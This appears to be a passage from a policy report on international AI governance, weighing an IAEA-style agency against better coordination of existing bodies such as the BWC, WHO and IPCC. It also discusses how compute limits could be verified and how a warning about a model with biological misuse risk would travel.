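The legal differences matter more. NPT safeguards check whether states without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise not to make them, but no treaty prohibits training a powerful AI model. Simon Chesterman, a law professor, has proposed banning autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, and AI that people might be unable to control or contain. Governments have not agreed to either ban, and it would be very hard to test whether a system falls under the second. A limit on computation would be easier to check, but the amount of computation is only loosely related to harm.

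AI also lacks a bargain like the NPT's, which offered civilian nuclear technology to states without nuclear weapons and promised them that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. The five recognised nuclear powers did not have to accept the same safeguards. If AI governance exempted the United States and China in the same way, inspectors would miss about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, of which the United States has about 75% and China 15%. An agreement that limited those two countries would be closer to the American–Soviet arms control treaties, in which each side inspected the other, than to the IAEA.

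### The proponents' replies

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, drawing on the NPT and the IAEA, proposed that AI chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots on a sample of chips matched it. If a developer used 1% of its declared chips for a secret run and inspectors examined 300 chips at random, the chance of missing every chip used in that run would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. Sampling cannot find undeclared chips, so Shavit also proposed monitoring the supply chain.

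*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If one method failed, another might still catch a violation. Baker and colleagues add that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools, and that the system would need protection against abuse. Their work makes verified limits on large training runs look feasible eventually, but it doesn't show that governments could verify a slowdown agreed next year.

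*International AI Institutions* describes Stafford and Trager's answer to the missing bargain. If one country is far ahead, those behind may have little hope of catching up and may accept limits in return for access to the technology or a share of the wealth it creates. This offer could appeal to many countries without large AI companies. It is less likely to persuade China, which is close enough to the leader to keep competing, and it becomes less attractive whenever a company publishes a capable model that anyone can download.

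A proposal by Trager and others avoids some of the difficulties over secrecy and enforcement. An international organisation would certify whether each country regulates AI properly, and members would restrict trade with countries that failed. National regulators would do the inspections, so international staff would see fewer company secrets. Stewart suggests a similar approach based on the IAEA's advisory missions on physical protection, in which outside experts review how well a country protects its nuclear material and facilities. Such reviews would not require measuring AI models the way inspectors measure nuclear material. But they depend on the host's cooperation and would be of little use against a government that wanted to cheat.

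Another objection is that an AI body modelled on the IAEA could take too long to develop. The IAEA opened in 1957, issued its first safeguards document in 1961, took on its central role after the NPT of 1968 and gained wider inspection powers only in 1997. Sepasspour and Law both doubt that AI governance can wait that long. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, replies that governments can act fast in a crisis, and cites the creation of the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. States also acted quickly through the IAEA after the Chernobyl disaster, adopting the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, in September 1986.

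The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident may be the easiest part of the nuclear regime to copy for AI. It obliges states to report accidents whose radiation could affect other countries, and it doesn't require an inventory of material or an agreed list of forbidden uses. An AI version would need a definition of a serious incident and a duty on companies to inform their governments. The Nordic proposal already includes joint reporting. Incident reporting would do little to slow AI development, but governments would learn about failures that companies might prefer to keep private, which could help them decide whether stricter controls were worth negotiating.

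Some critics object to strict control even if it works. Howard argues that central restrictions on advanced AI would favour the companies that already lead, as well as criminals willing to steal models. An agency that licensed large training runs could make it harder for new competitors to enter the market. Exempting smaller runs would reduce that problem, but as training became more efficient, more of the exempt runs could produce dangerous models.

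### Possible costs to the IAEA and the IPCC

An AI agency modelled on an existing institution could compete with it for staff, money or political attention. Competition for inspectors seems the least likely, because nuclear inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, while AI inspectors would need to understand chips and training software. The IAEA also needs computer security and machine learning specialists, but it already competes with AI companies for them.

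Competition for money is a more plausible concern, since a small number of governments pay for much of the UN's voluntarily funded work. The UN AI Panel depends partly on donations, and its first report acknowledges contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and a private donor, the Omidyar Network Fund. No published evidence indicates that any of the three governments cut its support for the IAEA or the IPCC as a result. However, a full AI inspectorate would cost far more than a panel, so the Panel's experience is weak evidence of how an inspectorate would affect other budgets.

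Nine rapporteurs helped with the Panel's first report. They were staff from the ITU, UNESCO, the UN human rights office, the UN's industrial development agency and its peace operations department. If this displaced other work, it did so at those five bodies and not at the IPCC, whose form the Panel borrowed.

Competition for political attention is the hardest to measure. Digital Journal reported in September 2026 that AI looked likely to dominate the week when world leaders meet at the UN. The IAEA's inspections in Iran had largely stopped by then, but disputes over access to Iran are much older than the recent interest in AI, so the halt is not evidence that AI had distracted governments. IPS Journal reports that many Security Council members said the Council's work on AI should not impinge on other UN agencies, so some governments are at least aware of the risk.

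The clearest loss to either the IAEA or the IPCC in 2026 was the United States' withdrawal from the IPCC. A month later, the United States voted against the members of the UN's AI panel. If the panel had been drawing support away from the IPCC, a government leaving the IPCC would probably have backed the panel. The United States rejected both, which suggests that a broader objection to UN authority harmed the IPCC more than any competition from the panel did.

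## One central AI body or coordination of existing ones

American opposition would be a serious obstacle to a central AI body, since the United States has rejected even bodies that only give advice. Other governments still want one, partly because AI governance overlaps with regimes such as the BWC and WHO. A single institution might see all of a biological risk when several institutions each see only part of it. The main alternative is to coordinate the existing institutions better.

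The two options differ less than they seem to, because a central AI body would still have to coordinate with existing ones. It would bring together the rules on AI, but it would not replace the BWC, WHO, the IAEA or the climate convention, which have their own treaties and members. Coordination would be simpler, since each of them would deal with one AI body instead of several.

### Six considerations from older regimes

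Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, draw lessons from trade, the environment and other fields. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. The WTO governs most of world trade, for example, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. Of the six considerations they weigh, two favour centralising AI governance, two count against it and two depend on the design. They do not apply these considerations separately to biological, nuclear and climate risks, for which the answers differ a good deal.

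The first argument for a central body is political power. The WTO is so influential that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. The UN Environment Programme has no such authority over environmental treaties, and Cihon and colleagues partly blame this for turf wars and the slow response to HFCs. The argument is strong for biological risk, because the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has four support staff and little influence over AI companies. But BWC members might drop a useful measure for fear of interfering with a powerful AI body. The IAEA already has authority over nuclear material and would gain little. A central body could help the climate regime by making companies disclose their energy use.

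Efficiency and participation also favour centralisation. Attending many forums is expensive, especially for poor countries and campaign groups, and each institution has to hire its own scarce AI specialists. These costs matter most for biological risk, since many BWC members lack the staff even to file declarations. The nuclear savings would be smaller, because someone who assesses AI in a reactor also has to understand reactors. Climate officials would benefit from a single method for measuring data centres' energy use, but the ITU can write one without a new institution. A central body would save money only if governments closed or shrank something else.

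Negotiating a central body could take years, which counts against it. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, took 125 countries 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be particularly slow because a few countries have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments. A seven-year delay would be most dangerous in biology, where a new model can change the risk in months. Nuclear regulators can wait longer because they can keep AI out of reactor control until they have rules for it. For the climate, a gas-fired power station built during the talks could run for decades.

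Central bodies can also be brittle. Companies need to lobby only one institution, and its mistakes affect everyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three bodies each have a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous biological capability, while one better-staffed central body has a 90% chance:

- If the three judge independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%.
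- The central body misses it 10% of the time.
- If the three all rely on the same company's report, they tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance that all of them miss it can approach 30%.

Several institutions are safer than one only if each has its own evidence. Such evidence is rare for AI's biological capabilities but easier to get for emissions or nuclear material. Cihon and colleagues think a central body could be less brittle with periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, which end a rule unless governments renew it. They also note that rich companies can influence a scattered system by sending people to every meeting.

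The fourth consideration is the trade-off between breadth and depth, because agreements with many members usually require less of each. Negotiators put few binding duties in the Paris Agreement so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States has since left it twice. A small group of countries with strict rules could cover most of today's leading AI companies, but not downloadable models from elsewhere. A few countries also host most data centres, so a climate agreement among them is possible in principle, though neither China nor the United States has signed even the voluntary Antalya pledge. Nuclear safeguards have achieved both breadth and depth, but they rest on a bargain that has no equivalent in AI governance.

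Forum shopping can help or harm. Developed countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over developing countries' protests. Campaigners and sympathetic governments took landmines out of a stalled UN forum and secured the Ottawa Treaty, which bans them. The climate benefited when governments took HFCs to the ozone treaty. A move from the BWC to the Geneva Protocol would probably weaken the rules on AI and biology. A central AI body would give governments another place to take the issue unless its founding text prevented this. Nuclear safeguards leave little room for forum shopping, since a government's inspection duties continue wherever it chooses to discuss AI.

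A central institution can reconcile its own rules, but separate institutions sometimes coordinate policy without one. Members of the climate convention, for example, have asked other organisations to cut emissions in their own fields. Trade agreements took decades to merge into the WTO. AI rules could conflict with WHO's task over pathogen data, but a central AI body would control only the AI rules. National regulators can deal with most duplication in nuclear plants, and the climate regime mainly lacks data.

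Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be desirable, but that a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it could block better attempts. They recommend monitoring whether existing institutions contradict each other, whether they take steps to complement each other, and whether they fill gaps.

### The case for strengthening what exists

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, prefer to strengthen the existing institutions. They describe AI governance as a weak regime complex, in which institutions have some links but mostly work separately. In their view, anything more ambitious, including a new central body, would face two kinds of obstacle. Governments distrust each other because they see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, and international organisations are already struggling with more members and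 harder problems than their founders expected.

With several institutions, cooperation can continue in one forum when it stalls in another. Roberts and colleagues point to climate policy after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, when cities, companies and national governments acted without waiting for a comprehensive treaty. They admit that this approach lets participants shirk or break their promises, and that small campaign groups cannot attend every forum.

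The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. Different institutions can handle scientific assessment, standards, the sharing of benefits and collective security, each with the members its task requires. They can start with voluntary rules where a treaty isn't achievable. But nobody directs the whole, so gaps and duplication are likely, and dissatisfied governments can set up rival bodies. The paper treats cyberspace as a warning of how far rivalry between major powers can fragment the governance of a field.

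Supporters of a central body can fairly reply that coordination cannot create a power that none of the participants has. No existing international organisation can order a company to delay a dangerous model, however well it works with the others. But a central body would get this power only from the governments that now withhold it. Some of them already have this power at home. The European Commission, for example, can require a company to restrict a general-purpose model in the EU market or withdraw it. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* suggests that countries recognise each other's safety certificates instead of creating a single regulator. That could work if the certificates were equally demanding. Otherwise, a company would go to the most lenient certifier.

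Research on the AI regime complex supports some of the worries about leaving it as it is. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* tracks the number, diversity, density of overlap and any hierarchy of international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024. His 2026 chapter compares the result with other policy fields. A related study by Geith and colleagues covers more than 100 institutions. It found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour, according to Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. Scholars of regime complexes expect this combination to produce the worst results.

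Guey and colleagues also scored 15 AI instruments and institutions on their membership rules and priorities. Those that admit members based on shared values emphasise rights and safety, while those open to any state give more weight to development and sovereignty. The scores depend on how the researchers read the founding texts, and China's organisation was only a proposal when they wrote. If the pattern is right, a single body would have to settle a dispute about the purpose of AI governance before it could coordinate anything.

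The central role also has more than one candidate. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China's organisation aims to promote global governance of AI and that the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. The founding agreement makes the organisation independent but commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. Governments that want one central body would first have to agree on which one, and the United States is unlikely to accept either the UN or an organisation in Shanghai.

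### New instruments without new authority

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Roberts, has since become more critical of the existing system. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, he argues that AI governance has too many declarations and advisory bodies with no power to enforce anything. He compares this to printing money. The first declaration can set an agenda, but by the tenth or twentieth, governments and companies have learned that nothing happens if they ignore it. Meanwhile, the public may believe that somebody is dealing with the problem, which reduces the pressure for binding law.

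Floridi accepts voluntary rules that prepare for law, as early data protection guidelines did in Europe, but objects to those that replace it. A text that prepares for law should have a review or expiry date, a timetable for a binding successor, duties for named actors, and monitoring. The Antalya AI pledge and the UN AI Dialogue are both due for review, but neither has a timetable for binding rules, so his criticism fits them fairly well.

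Floridi's view fits the companies' biological thresholds less well, because laws in the EU and California have begun to require safety policies of this kind. He would probably answer that these laws are regional, and that he expects the step from voluntary to binding rules to be much harder internationally. He also thinks narrow agreements on catastrophic risks are more feasible than a general framework, and experience with biological limits supports this.

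In April 2026, a group of officials and specialists gave a different answer. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed that a growing number of instruments was not in itself a problem, since some fragmentation is natural while governments work towards shared norms. They wanted maps that show companies when complying with one framework largely satisfies another. They also warned that harmonisation could reduce every rule to its least demanding version. Mapping is a reasonable answer to duplication, but it does not give anyone the power to enforce voluntary rules.

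Floridi and his former co-authors therefore disagree less than they appear to. Floridi does not insist on a single organisation either, and would accept national regulators that recognise and enforce each other's decisions. Roberts and colleagues trust expert information and peer pressure more, while Floridi wants consequences for those who ignore the rules.

### Tools for managing overlap

Most of the practical tools are older than AI governance, and their record is mixed. One is a clause in an institution's founding text that defers to another body. The WTO's 1995 agreement on food safety presumes that a country's rules are lawful if they conform to the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the FAO and WHO run together. This gave voluntary standards legal weight, but it also made governments fight harder over them. Later in 1995 the commission approved limits for growth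 hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, and the EU kept its ban on the beef even after losing a WTO case. Such a clause needs a competent body to defer to. An AI treaty could defer to the BWC on what counts as a biological weapon, but not yet on how dangerous a model is, because BWC members have not created their scientific mechanism.

Liaison officers and observer seats are cheaper. They let one institution learn of another's plans before making a conflicting decision, but the host's members have to agree. The secretariat of the biodiversity convention asked for a seat on the WTO council that oversees TRIPS, the agreement whose patent rules clashed with the convention's. WTO members decide such requests by consensus, and this one remained unresolved for more than twenty years. Observer seats are thus hardest to get when two regimes are in dispute, which is when they would be most useful. BWC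 members would have to approve a formal role for an AI body in their meetings, but the BWC's support unit can much more easily hold informal briefings like the one with the EU's AI Office.

Institutions can also share a secretariat. The three main conventions on hazardous chemicals and waste have had a joint executive secretary since 2011 and hold their conferences back to back, which saves administrative work and travel. Each convention's members still make their own decisions. One of the three requires consensus to add a chemical to its list, and a few governments have kept white asbestos off it since 2006. A joint secretariat for the BWC and an AI body would likewise leave the BWC's consensus rule in place. The ITU already works with WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization on a health initiative (ITU, 2026). It covers the use of AI in health, and preparing for misuse would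 need a new mandate and different staff.

Shared scientific reports have a better record. In 2002 the parties to the ozone and climate treaties both asked for advice on chemicals that affected both treaties. The IPCC and the ozone treaty's technology panel published a joint report in 2005 that gave both sets of negotiators the same figures on HFCs. The Kigali Amendment followed only in 2016, so a shared report does not make governments act quickly. But the 2005 report did prevent each treaty from relying on experts who ignored the other treaty. The UN AI Panel and BWC specialists could write a similar brief on biological misuse, if both had a mandate and the Panel accepted that some of the evidence would also concern state programmes.

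Orchestration means that one institution gets another to do a job the first cannot do well itself. The G20 gave much of its work on international tax to the OECD, an arrangement that Roberts and colleagues cite as a model for AI. The OECD had the expertise, and in 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. But many developing countries thought the OECD favoured rich ones, and in 2023 African governments won a vote to start work on a UN tax convention. The American government has also disowned the 2021 deal. An intermediary therefore needs both expertise and broad acceptance. The OECD could measure AI's economic effects for the G20, but it would be a poor choice for biological weapons, because it has little experience with them and neither China nor Russia is a member.

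The UN coordinates its own work on AI through the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. According to the ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, a UN committee on programmes set up the group in October 2020, and more than 50 UN entities now belong to it. They exchange information, build their own AI expertise and cooperate on training for governments. The ITU and UNESCO provide the group's secretariat, and it recently became permanent. The committee answers to the Chief Executives Board (CEB), which brings together the heads of UN agencies, and CEB (2026) lists better coordination on AI among the board's work for 2025.

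The working group's most visible product is information about what UN agencies do. The ITU counted 729 UN projects on AI in 2025, up from 406 the year before, and the group contributes to a public database of more than 800. The database can reveal duplication, but an 80% increase in one year may mean that agencies are starting projects faster than anyone can coordinate them. There is no public sign that the group has made an agency drop or merge a project. The group consists of UN staff, so it has no authority over governments or companies. To help with the risks discussed here, it would need a small subgroup on biological, nuclear and climate questions, with a named contact in each responsible institution.

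### A warning about a new model

Suppose an American company tests a new general-purpose model six weeks before release and finds that it would significantly help people with basic training make a known pathogen. The company can add safeguards or delay the release. Others could also reduce the danger if they knew about it. For example, DNA suppliers could tighten their checks on orders, and health ministries could make sure that laboratories can detect the pathogen.

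| | Who would hear before release | Who could act | Where it would probably stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangements | The company's leaders; the EU's AI Office; perhaps a government AI institute that tests the model | The company; the European Commission within the EU; the US government, if it knew and had legal grounds | At the AI Office, because of confidentiality rules |
| Coordination | The same, plus named contacts at WHO, the BWC support unit and health ministries | The same, plus health ministries and DNA suppliers | With the company or its home government, if either refused to share the warning |
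| A central body | The body's staff, and whoever they chose to tell | The body, if it could order a delay | In its governing board, or because the company's home country had not joined |

Today, the older institutions would probably learn of the warning from the company's published system card. WHO's health regulations define a reportable event broadly enough to include an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, but governments wrote them with outbreaks and accidents in mind. A government would have to stretch the definition to report a model, and the United States has left WHO. The BWC support unit could circulate the public system card but not assess it. BWC members might discuss the warning at their next annual meeting, and the UN AI Panel could include it in its next report, months after the release.

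Coordination would mostly reduce the number of times the warning has to be passed on. Today it might go from the company to the AI Office, then to a national AI authority and then to that country's health ministry. If each of these three steps has an 80% chance of happening in time, the chance that the warning reaches the ministry in time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the AI Office could contact health ministries directly, there would be only two steps and the chance would be 64%. The chance would be the same with a central body in the AI Office's place, because that body would still have to tell the health ministries. The advantage of a central body over coordination would be the power to delay a release worldwide.

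A direct route would need an agreed form of notice. It should state what kind of help the model gives, how sure the testers are and what precautions make sense, without explaining how to misuse the model. An attacker could learn from even a careful notice which model to try, so fewer people should see it before the safeguards are in place. False alarms would also be a problem, since health ministries would soon ignore a system that sent them a warning about every new model. The AI Office, a few government AI institutes and WHO could test such a notice without a new treaty, though they would need companies' permission or a change in the confidentiality rules.

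A central body could do more if its members allowed it. Its staff could test the model themselves and order the company to delay release. But the company would argue that its safeguards were sufficient, its home government might support it, and the board would have to decide within six weeks on evidence that specialists interpret differently. If the body had to refer questions about biological weapons to the BWC, it would probably not get an answer in time. And if the company had already published the model's weights, an order to delay would come too late, and the most useful remaining step would be to warn the laboratories and DNA suppliers.
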